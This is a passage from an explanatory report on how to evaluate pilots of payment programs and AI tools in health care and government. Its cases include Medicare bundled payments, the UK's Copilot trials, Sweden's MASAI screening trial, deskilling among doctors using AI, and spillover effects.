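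Evaluators also cannot rely on comparing volunteers with non-participants that resemble them. Einav and colleagues found that hospitals' size, ownership, teaching status, quality scores and location together explained only about a quarter of the variation in their usual claims, and even less of the variation in how they responded to the pilot.

### When volunteers make a program look worse

Selection on levels can make a useless program look effective. *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs* (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023) found a different kind of selection, which made an effective program's impact look smaller than it was. The paper studied an earlier pilot, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement, which hospitals could join from late 2013. By the end of 2016, about 300 of roughly 2,530 eligible hospitals had joined for hip and knee replacements.

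Difference-in-differences gave a 3% reduction in spending per episode. To avoid relying on parallel trends, Gupta and colleagues looked for something that affected a hospital's decision to join but had no other influence on its later spending. They used the payment formula, which based each hospital's target on its past spending, so hospitals that had spent more could expect larger payoffs. Hospitals that did many operations could also spread the fixed costs of joining over more patients. The researchers compared hospitals above the median in both past spending and number of operations with all the others.

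Suppose participation was 10 percentage points higher among hospitals with the stronger incentive, and their average spending fell by an extra 1.1% (both figures are invented). If the incentive affected spending only by getting hospitals to join, the extra 10% of hospitals that joined produced the whole difference, so they must have reduced their spending by 1.1 ÷ 0.10 = 11%. Economists call this method an instrumental variable, and the study's actual estimate using it was also 11%. Gupta and colleagues then used a further model to estimate a reduction of 10% across all participating hospitals, and of 13% if every eligible hospital took part.

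Most of the gap between 3% and 10% comes from what would have happened without the pilot. In general,

difference-in-differences = effect on participants + (participants' change without the pilot − non-participants' change).

Gupta and colleagues estimate that, without the pilot, spending at participating hospitals would have fallen by 6.8 percentage points less than elsewhere. Combining this gap with the estimated 10% reduction gives −10 + 6.8 = −3.2, close to the 3% reduction from the standard method. Earlier data showed signs of the gap, as hospitals that stayed out had already been reducing their use of nursing facilities and similar care faster than those that later joined.

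The researchers also found no evidence that hospitals joined because they could save more than others. This differs somewhat from CJR, and they suggest timing as an explanation. Hospitals in CJR decided whether to leave after seeing two years of their own results. Hospitals in the earlier pilot had to decide whether to join before they had tried to coordinate care with outside doctors and nursing facilities, so they may not have known how well they would do. The price formulas may also matter, because when the target is based on a hospital's own past spending, a hospital that has always spent little gets a low target and can't count on an easy bonus.

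The 11% estimate applies directly only to hospitals whose decision to participate depended on the financial incentive, fewer than 20% of those eligible. The estimates for other hospitals depend on the further model, and a test that finds no selection on slopes can't rule out a modest amount. The method would also fail if large, high-spending hospitals would have cut spending anyway. Gupta and colleagues checked earlier trends and found that their measure of the incentive didn't predict changes in care for other conditions, which makes that less likely. They also found a large increase in repeat operations, a harm that CMS didn't monitor.

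In another comparison, selection made little difference. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study Finds No Spending Difference Between Voluntary, Mandated Bundled Payment Programs* (2021) describes a *JAMA* study by Joshua Liao's team that found no difference in spending reductions between voluntary and compulsory participants. Because the bias may be large or small and can go in either direction, officials can't correct for it by discounting every voluntary pilot's savings by a standard amount.

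### Participants who drop out

Providers that can choose to join a pilot can usually choose to leave it, which causes a further round of selection. Across 18 finished pilots with final evaluations, GAO found that the share of participating provider organisations that dropped out ranged from 0 to 78%. Some left because they had lost money or feared that they would. Others cited paperwork, merged, moved to another program or no longer had enough Medicare patients to qualify. Several evaluators noted that the organisations that left tended to be small.

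Suppose a pilot has no effect on its 100 clinics. By luck or long habit, 60 of them spend $100 less per patient than their targets and 40 spend $150 more, so on average they are on target. If the 40 leave to avoid penalties, the remaining clinics will all appear to have saved $100 per patient.

Evaluators can guard against this by counting every clinic that started, including those that left. This gives a fair estimate of the effect of enrolling clinics in a program they are free to leave. But if 78% of clinics leave early, most of those counted spent most of the pilot under the normal rules, and evaluators can learn little from the result about the effect of staying in.

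### The case for volunteers

Innovation Center officials told GAO that voluntary pilots may be appropriate when a payment design hasn't been tested enough to justify imposing it. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a new AI system that could wrongly deny people care or income. Volunteers have agreed to the risk and can stop if things go wrong. They may also put more effort into making the system work, so a voluntary pilot can only show whether it works at all for willing participants. If it fails with them, officials have good reason not to impose it on everyone else.

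Compulsory pilots are also harder to sustain politically. CJR, Medicare's joint replacement pilot, had an excellent design, but in half of its areas the compulsory trial lasted less than two of its planned five years. CMS cancelled two other compulsory pilots before they began. Officials may learn more from a voluntary pilot that runs to the end than from a compulsory one that Congress or a new administration cuts short.

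Volunteers can be the right group to study if the national program will also be voluntary, because officials then need to know how it affects those who would join. Results for reluctant hospitals matter less. But the first volunteers may differ from those who join later, once the program is familiar.

Selection can also be favourable. If providers know how much they can improve, a voluntary program attracts those that can do the most good and spares the others the cost of taking part. In CJR this benefit was small. Einav and colleagues estimate that, assuming patients were no worse off, the voluntary version was still modestly better for society than normal payment. But the voluntary version also paid some hospitals bonuses for little or no improvement.

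Those bonuses can outweigh Medicare's savings. According to Health Capital Consultants' *Study Questions Sustainability of Voluntary Bundled Payments*, one voluntary program cost Medicare more than $170 million over four years after bonuses. Researchers blamed the loss partly on hospitals joining when they expected to earn money. The program saved money only in its fourth year, after reforms that included requiring participating hospitals to sign up for whole groups of related services.

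Officials also told GAO that turning a voluntary pilot into a compulsory program is hard because they can't easily predict savings from providers that never volunteered. The Innovation Center now plans to make more of its pilots compulsory. It started one for organ transplants in July 2025 and another for episodes of care in January 2026. A third, for outpatient specialists, should start in January 2027.

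### Volunteers in the UK's Copilot trials

Governments that test AI tools on their own staff face a similar problem, because the people who want the tool tend to get it and evaluators then ask them how well it works. The UK government did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Copilot drafts emails and summarises documents, so its mistakes usually do less harm than those of a system that reviews medical claims. The trials are still useful here because several departments tested the same product in different ways.

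The largest trial gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from September 30 to December 31, 2024. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, in which users chose a range for the time they thought they saved. The evaluators had no comparison group and calculated the average from the midpoint of each range, using 60 minutes for the highest category.

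The survey was answered by 7,115 people, or 36% of licence holders, and they seem to have been keener users than the rest. Of those who responded, 2% had never used Copilot, whereas usage records show that about 20% of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If every answer was accurate but everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would have been about 9 minutes a day. The true average could be anywhere between that and the survey's average, or lower if respondents overestimated their savings.

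The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relies mainly on a diary in which staff recorded each use of Copilot for a week and estimated how long the task would have taken without it. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost instead of saved. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

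The random sample could have shown whether volunteers benefit more than other staff, but only about 54 of the 300 usable diaries (18%) came from that sample. Roughly 18% of the people in the random sample returned a diary, compared with about 35% of the volunteers, so enthusiasm may have affected who responded even among people chosen at random. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but with so few diaries it could have missed a real difference. It did not compare the groups' time savings.

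To check the diaries, the evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The table compares the two kinds of evidence:

| Task | Average saving in diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with / without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 / 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 / 4 |
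| Making presentations | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 / 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 / 2.7 |

The set tasks may have been shorter or easier than those in the diaries, so the direction of each result matters more than its size in minutes. Both kinds of evidence favour Copilot for summaries. For data analysis, staff reported a large time saving, but the observed users were slower and less accurate than people without Copilot. Their presentations took less time but were much less accurate. Each average comes from only two or three people, so one slow reader could account for much of the gap in summarising. The department concluded that self-reporting had probably biased its results only slightly, but 11 people are too few to support that.

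Saving time also doesn't necessarily lead to more or better work. Some staff spent the time on policy or strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that productivity had risen, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed an improvement. The department adds that productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on it, so the result doesn't show that Copilot had no effect.

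The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) was one of two other departments that did more to correct for bias. It gave 3,549 licences to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues, then surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But it had no data from before the trial, so it could compare the groups only at the end. Staff who were already quicker at these tasks might have been more likely to get a licence, a bias known as selection on levels. DWP acknowledges that its adjustments may not have removed all such bias.

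The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), assigned 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its roles. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants' reported time savings came to about 60 minutes a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

| Trial | Who got licences | Main adjustment for bias | Average saving per working day |
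|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies | None | 26 min |
| DWP | Volunteers and nominees | Comparison with non-users | 19 min |
| HMRC, as reported by Collab365 | Random selection of staff | Uneven use and survey response | 12 min |

The estimates get smaller as the methods get stricter, as one would expect if enthusiasts had inflated the first figure. But the departments do different work, and some of their staff may have had fewer tasks that suited Copilot. All three figures also depend on people's estimates of their own time. Random selection prevents enthusiasts from getting most of the licences, but it doesn't make those estimates more accurate.

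These differences matter when a department decides how many licences to buy. In October 2025, HMRC began rolling out 32,000 licences, rising to 50,000 in 2026. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the rollout followed a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year. If that projection covers all 50,000 licences, each person would save 40 hours a year, or a little under an hour a week. That is close to the result from HMRC's random selection. At 26 minutes a day, the same licences would save nearly five million hours a year. Neither projection shows whether HMRC would answer taxpayers faster.

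## How long must a pilot run?

The UK government's largest Copilot trial lasted three months, and CMS plans to run WISeR for six years. A pilot's length matters because a system's effects can change long after launch, and some take years to appear.

Start-up faults like those in WISeR can make early results too pessimistic. Evaluators can leave out the start-up period, but then the pilot has to run longer.

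Early results can also be too optimistic. Staff may take more care while a system is new and managers are watching. Doctors may learn what gets a request approved, which is one possible reason WISeR's effect shrank in its second quarter. Staff who rely on an AI system may lose the skill to work without it, and the loss may not show until the system fails. Other harms develop slowly, such as a tumour that grows for a year after a screening program misses it.

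An agency therefore has to decide how long to run the system and how long to track its effects. The system must run long enough for staff and the public to settle into new habits. Evaluators must follow the people it affected until the outcomes appear, and they can keep doing so after the agency has switched it off.

### How a fading effect misleads

Suppose AI review of claims cuts the use of a treatment by 20% at first, and the effect then fades as doctors learn to get around it. If it loses the same fraction of its size every month, the effect after t months is

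E(t) = 20% × e^(−t/12).

The 12 is the time constant, in months. After one year, the effect has fallen to about 37% of its original size, or 7.4%. An evaluator who runs the pilot for T months and reports the average effect will find

average = 20% × (12/T) × (1 − e^(−T/12)).

The average reduction over six months is 20% × 2 × 0.393, or about 16%. Over six years, it is 20% × 1/6 × 0.998, or about 3%. If the review costs as much to run as a 5% reduction saves, it would save much more than it costs during a six-month pilot but lose money over six years. The agency would do best to stop after about 17 months, when the effect drops below 5%.

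A falling trend during the pilot would be a warning, but it wouldn't show where the fall would end. The table compares this program with another invented one, whose effect also starts at 20% but levels off at 10%, following 10% + 10% × e^(−t/5):

| | Average over first 6 months | Effect at month 6 | Effect at month 18 | Average over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades to nothing | 15.7% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
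| Levels off at 10% | 15.8% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 10.7% |

At month 6, the two effects are less than a percentage point apart, and ordinary variation in medical data would hide the difference. By month 18, one effect is more than twice as large as the other.

### A hospital program whose benefit disappeared

In England, one program's early benefit didn't last. In October 2008, all 24 eligible hospital organisations in the northwest joined Advancing Quality, a program modelled on an American one. It scored hospitals on measures of care, such as whether pneumonia patients received antibiotics within six hours of arriving. According to *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, the best-scoring quarter of hospitals received a 4% bonus in the first year and the next quarter received 2%.

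*Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) examined deaths within 30 days of admission for pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks. It compared the 18 months before the program's launch with the 18 months after, and the northwest with the rest of England. It used conditions outside the program as a further comparison. Mortality fell by an extra 1.3 percentage points, or 890 fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 260 to 1,500).

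Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, then added another 24 months of data. The table uses figures from a fuller evaluation by McDonald, Boaden and colleagues (2015), *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme*. Its estimates compare only the two parts of the country, without the second comparison that Sutton's team used, so the early effect is 0.9 points instead of 1.3:

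| Period | Mortality in the northwest | Mortality in the rest of England | Estimated effect since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before launch | 20.5% | 18.9% | |
| First 18 months | 18.9% | 18.1% | −0.9 points |
| Next 24 months | 17.1% | 15.8% | −0.1 points |

The estimates differ slightly from what simple subtraction gives because the researchers adjusted for hospital and quarter. The later estimate has a confidence interval of −0.6 to 0.3, so it is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm. Mortality in the northwest kept falling, but the rest of England caught up.

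An official deciding after 18 months would have had a strong case for expanding the program. McDonald's team estimated that it cost just over £13 million and produced health gains worth £134 million. Two other English regions adopted the same measures after the early results came out.

Several things may explain what happened next. Hospitals may have made the easiest improvements first. The program also depended on a few specialist nurses and data staff who kept reminding doctors what to do, and junior doctors regularly moved to other hospitals, so their replacements needed the same reminders. But the hospitals' scores on the measures kept rising, so a simple loss of effort is unlikely.

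The payment rules also changed when the first 18 months ended. In April 2010, penalties for missing targets replaced the bonuses. McDonald and colleagues found no significant effect of this change on the hospitals' scores, though they had no scores from other regions for comparison.

Hospitals elsewhere may also have copied the northwest. The two regions that adopted the measures can't explain much of the result, because treating them separately still leaves an estimated effect of only −0.2 points. Informal copying across the rest of the country is harder to rule out. The northwest's hospitals also improved their care for conditions outside the program, which could distort a comparison between conditions but doesn't explain why the northwest lost its lead on the conditions in the program.

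The early benefit may also have been smaller than it seemed. The northwest started with higher mortality, so its hospitals may have been following a different trend from the rest. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* (Kreif, Grieve and colleagues, 2015) used a better-matched comparison group, weighting hospitals elsewhere so that their combined mortality closely tracked the northwest's before the program. With this group, the early effect shrank to 0.45 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a fifth of the time. The matching used only six quarters of earlier data, so this doesn't prove that the early benefit was zero. Either way, the longer follow-up would have stopped officials from relying on an effect that had faded or had never been as large as it seemed.

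### Why a breast-screening trial needed two years of follow-up

In Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, the later results supported the early ones. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

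The main worry was that using fewer readers would lead to more missed cancers. A missed cancer may be found as an "interval cancer", which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Swedish women go for screening every 18 months to two years, so the researchers had to wait about that long. They also needed many women because interval cancers are rare. They calculated that, if AI made no difference, 100,000 participants would give them at least an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers.

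The researchers released their results in three steps:

| Published | Women analysed | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 80,020 | 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.1 |
| March 2025 | 105,915 | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 |
| January 2026 | 105,915 | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 |

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the trial's first results, which served as a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 per 1,000 or lower. The rate was twice that, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The difference in detection between the groups was still just short of statistical significance.

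*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) found that, with all participants included, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers. The difference was clear, but finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms and treating those harms women needlessly. Lång and colleagues also warn that a more sensitive test may find a backlog of cancers in its first round and fewer extra ones later. They cite digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers but hasn't convincingly reduced interval cancers.

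*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases".

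Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Although chance affects both numbers, most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Radiologists might have found some of them at that screening, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

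Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group's figure is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), where 338 is the number of cancers screening found and 82 the number it missed, so every harmless cancer that screening finds also raises the figure.

### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

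MASAI couldn't show whether radiologists would come to depend on the software over many years. Lång and colleagues note that evidence of the software's safety could encourage over-reliance. Evaluators can detect a loss of skill only by watching people work without the AI system.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, and used it only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations after the launch at each centre. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.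 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. But doctors found only about six per 100 examinations, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of nearly half.

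A longer study in Japan found no such loss in detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes how Okumura's team followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while the others stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its authors included developers of the software. Both findings could be right if doctors relax when they first get the software and later recover, or if the effect depends on how a clinic uses it. Three months of data from Poland can't show whether the drop lasted.

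*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, with AI devices installed at 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities. The study found that AI raised detection regardless of doctors' skill. But detection with the device could stay high even if doctors' own skills declined.

Lost skill can also make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before the software arrives. A year later, they find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. Comparing days with and without AI gives a benefit of 11 percentage points, but the detection rate has risen by only 5 points since before the software arrived. The other 6 points reflect the doctors' lost skill. An evaluator could avoid this mistake by keeping some clinics entirely without the software.

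### When early measures can stand in for late outcomes

Evaluators often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use something they can measure sooner. The relationship between the two is

late effect = (early effect × link) + other effects.

An early measure is a good substitute for a late outcome if evaluators know how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the measure, the new system doesn't alter that relationship, and the system has little effect on the outcome in other ways.

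In MASAI, the early measure was the number of cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. That is a ratio of about −0.14, compared with −1 if each extra cancer found had meant one fewer interval cancer. A rise in detection was therefore not enough to prove a benefit. Detection was still a good safety check, because a sharp fall would almost certainly have meant missed cancers, which would have been reason enough to stop the trial early.

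Observational studies link higher adenoma detection during colonoscopy to fewer later cancers. But the same rise in detection might prevent fewer cancers if the software mainly finds extra small growths that would have stayed harmless. Evaluators with enough patients can check this by counting advanced adenomas separately, as the Polish researchers did.

Advancing Quality's measures were more seriously misleading. Between the first 18 months and the next 24, the average score for giving heart-failure patients proper discharge instructions rose from 29% to 55%, and the score for taking blood cultures from pneumonia patients before antibiotics rose from 63% to 82%. But the mortality benefit disappeared over the same period. McDonald and colleagues also found no significant link between prompt antibiotics and mortality.

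Part of the problem was that hospitals could exclude patients from a measure, sometimes for good reason. Non-smokers, for example, don't need advice on quitting. Hospitals scored about 98% or more on checking pneumonia patients' oxygen levels, but about 60% when the researchers included the excluded patients. The scores also depended on what staff wrote down, and hospitals had a financial reason to improve their records as well as their care. The same risk arises if an agency pays an AI vendor according to a measure and then uses that measure to judge the pilot.

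The best early measures are closely related to the final outcome and hard for anyone with a stake in the result to influence. For a system that reviews treatments for back problems, emergency visits in the following weeks could reveal some serious harm, but a normal number of visits wouldn't show that patients were still well two years later.

### What waiting costs

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results. Recruitment lasted 20 months, follow-up of the last women took two years, and the final paper appeared just over a year after that. A vendor can replace its software several times in that period, so the researchers kept the mammograms to retest them with newer versions.

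If the system works, delay also wastes radiologists' time. In the trial, AI saved about 0.92 readings per woman. For a country that screens a million women a year, each year of delay would mean about 920,000 more readings, or 18,000 hours of radiologists' time at the researchers' assumed rate of 50 readings an hour. But a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean about 350 more for every million women screened.

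Whether officials should wait for a pilot's final results depends partly on how well the early results predict them. Once MASAI had shown that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, a large rise in missed cancers was unlikely. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions had already started to adopt the technology when the final results came out. Adopting it before then was a reasonable risk. An early drop in treatments, like WISeR's, predicts much less about patients' health, so it gives officials little reason to skip the longer follow-up.

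An agency can sometimes expand to a few more places while evaluators continue to follow the original groups, so that fewer people have to wait for the system. This works well for outcomes of a single decision, such as a cancer missed on one mammogram, because evaluators can track them even if the system later changes. To measure whether effects fade or staff lose skills, the agency must keep the system running in some places and keep it out of others. If the comparison group also gets the system after a year, evaluators can no longer measure the effect of a second year of use.

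## What happens to people and organisations outside the pilot?

A pilot can affect its comparison group even if nobody in that group ever gets the system. Doctors work on both sides of a county line, patients travel, and job seekers inside and outside a program apply for the same vacancies. Economists use the term "spillover" for an effect on people or organisations not assigned to the pilot. Difference-in-differences and simple randomised trials both assume that no spillover reaches the comparison group.

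Suppose an agency introduces AI review of a procedure in one county and uses an identical county next door for comparison. Doctors in each county normally perform 1,000 of these procedures a year, and nothing else changes. The table shows two ways in which the pilot could affect the county next door:

| What happens next door | Change in pilot county | Change in comparison county | Difference-in-differences | Change in both counties together |
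|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who work in both counties order fewer procedures there too | −150 | −50 | −100 | −200 |
| Patients cross the county line to avoid review | −150 | +50 | −200 | −100 |

In the first case, evaluators report half of the total reduction. In the second, they report twice the total, because they count each patient who moved as both a fall in the pilot county and a rise in the neighbouring one.

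With a much larger comparison group, such as all the states outside WISeR, those 50 procedures would barely affect the estimate, and evaluators would report a reduction of about 150 in both cases. That figure is right for the pilot county but leaves out what happened elsewhere. Evaluators also couldn't use it to predict the effect of a national program, because the pilot can't show whether the 50 patients would win approval or go without the procedure once review is nationwide.

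### Patients whom the joint replacement pilot didn't cover

Medicare's joint replacement pilot changed payment only for traditional Medicare patients, but its hospitals also treated people in private Medicare Advantage plans. *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects on patients* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) used CMS's lottery to test whether the care of Medicare Advantage patients changed too. The study covered about 400,000 patients at 1,500 hospitals in the pilot and comparison areas in 2016 and 2017, while participation was still compulsory.

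The main outcome was the share of patients who went from hospital to a nursing facility or similar institution. According to J-PAL's *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform*, that share fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 10%, among traditional Medicare patients. It also fell by 3.3 points, or nearly 12%, among Medicare Advantage patients, although the pilot gave hospitals no direct reason to change how they treated them.

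The spillover probably happened because most of the work of changing how a hospital discharges patients comes at the start. Hospitals that changed care most for traditional Medicare patients also changed it most for the others, and the spillover was larger at hospitals with more patients in the pilot. The researchers consider this evidence suggestive.

An evaluation that looked only at traditional Medicare would have missed much of the pilot's effect. Suppose a hospital replaces joints for 200 traditional Medicare patients and 100 Medicare Advantage patients. The study's estimates imply about seven fewer institutional stays in the first group and three fewer in the second, so nearly a third of the reduction is among patients the pilot didn't cover. The savings from those three avoided stays would go first to the private plans. If patients recover just as well at home, the pilot did more good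 than Medicare's own accounts would show.

Comparing traditional Medicare patients with Medicare Advantage patients at the same hospitals would have made the pilot seem to have done almost nothing, even though the two groups have the same surgeons and live in the same places. The difference between their changes is only −3.4 − (−3.3) = −0.1 points. Evaluators of WISeR would risk the same mistake if they compared these two groups in the six pilot states.

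Other studies of the joint replacement pilot have produced conflicting results on spillovers. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* (Kim and Jacobson, 2025) examined nearly 313,000 operations in California. The share of patients discharged to their homes rose by 3.4% in traditional Medicare, 4.7% in Medicare Advantage and 2.3% among younger patients without Medicare. But California had only three pilot areas, and when the researchers adjusted for this, all three confidence intervals extended down to about zero. The paper also cites a Florida study that found spillovers even to patients having other operations, and two studies of private insurance claims that found none. The national lottery is stronger evidence than results from one state, but the size of the spillover remains in dispute.

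### Surgeons who work on both sides

Spillovers within the pilot areas do not affect the comparison areas, but surgeons who operate in both can bring new habits from one to the other. Zeng (2026), in *Practice-Style Spillovers from Bundled Payment Reform*, identified such surgeons in New York State. After the pilot began, the share of their Medicare patients in comparison areas who went home with professional home care rose by 11.4 percentage points more than the share for other surgeons there.

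Zeng then removed these surgeons' patients, and the patients of colleagues who had operated with them, from the comparison group. The estimated effects of the pilot grew by 19% to 81%, depending on the outcome and the type of insurance. Zeng concludes that the usual method understates the effect by 40–50%.

That correction is probably too large. The surgeons who worked on both sides had only 613 patients in 2013 and 2014, whereas the new comparison left out more than 28,000 Medicare patients over five years. Most of those must have been patients of the surgeons' colleagues, whose practice showed no clear change. Much of the difference between the old and new estimates may therefore come from comparing the pilot areas with a different mix of hospitals. The study is better evidence that surgeons carry habits across the pilot's boundary than of how much this distorts the national results.

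### When a pilot takes something from others

Pilots can also draw staff and attention away from people they don't cover. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* looked for this effect in Advancing Quality, the English program that rewarded hospitals for their care of certain conditions. It examined about 3.7 million patients with any of 50 other emergency conditions and found no significant change in their mortality on average.

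The average combined two opposing effects. Among patients whose physicians had no contact with the program, mortality rose by 0.32 points compared with the rest of England. But mortality among a physician's other patients was 0.008 points lower for each patient with a rewarded condition the physician treated per quarter. The study suggests that hospitals diverted resources to the rewarded conditions, while physicians who treated those conditions learned something that helped their other patients. At these rates, a physician would need to treat about 0.32 ÷ 0.008 = 40 patients with rewarded conditions a quarter for the learning to offset the harm. The average in the northwest was 33. This calculation assumes that physicians learn as much from each additional patient as from the last, and it leaves out anything they learn from colleagues.

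Diversion could also have inflated the 1.3-point fall in mortality that the program's first evaluation reported. Mortality from six other conditions rose in the northwest relative to the rest of England, and subtracting that rise produced about 0.4 points of the reported fall. The subtraction is correct if something unrelated to the program was raising mortality throughout the northwest. If the program itself caused the rise, the subtraction counted harm to some patients as a benefit to others. The rise was also small enough that chance could explain it.

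### Measuring displacement in France

Helping one person find a job can leave someone else without one. The French government paid private agencies to give intensive job counselling to young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment designed to test whether the graduates who got counselling were taking jobs from those who didn't.

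The researchers held two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second determined which individuals in each area would receive the offer. An ordinary trial has only the second lottery, so everyone in its comparison group competes with people in the program. Job seekers in the 0% areas formed a comparison group that did not face this competition.

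J-PAL reports that after eight months, job seekers who were offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than job seekers in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without counselling. Compared with no program, the offer therefore improved a person's chances by only 0.4 points (2.5 − 2.1), too little to distinguish from zero. After 12 months, even the advantage over others in the same area had disappeared.

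To see what such a design adds, let y₁(s) be the average outcome for people in the program when it covers a share s of their area, and y₀(s) the average for people outside it. An ordinary trial measures y₁(s) − y₀(s). The effect of covering everyone is

y₁(1) − y₀(0) = [y₁(s) − y₀(s)] + [y₀(s) − y₀(0)] + [y₁(1) − y₁(s)].

The second term is the program's effect on people outside it, which was −2.1 points in France. The third is how participants' results change as more people join, for example because they start to compete with each other. An ordinary trial in a single area can't measure either term.

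The French estimate of displacement is uncertain. The estimated loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers couldn't show that it grew with the share of people offered counselling. This may be because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share offered counselling from 25% to 75% of eligible graduates therefore raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points. Only 35% of those offered counselling enrolled, which weakened the contrast further. The best evidence for displacement is that the estimated loss was larger where jobs were scarce. J-PAL puts the loss to job seekers outside the program at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets.

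The same thing could happen with an AI system that helps people apply for anything in fixed supply. Suppose a city has 500 subsidised flats and 5,000 applicants, and gives half of them an AI assistant that improves their applications. If assisted applicants get 350 flats and the others get 150, the assistant seems to raise a person's chance of a flat from 6% to 14%. But the city would still house only 500 people if everyone got the assistant. Evaluators could detect this before a national launch by giving the assistant to different shares of applicants in different cities.

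### Backlogs that appear only at full scale

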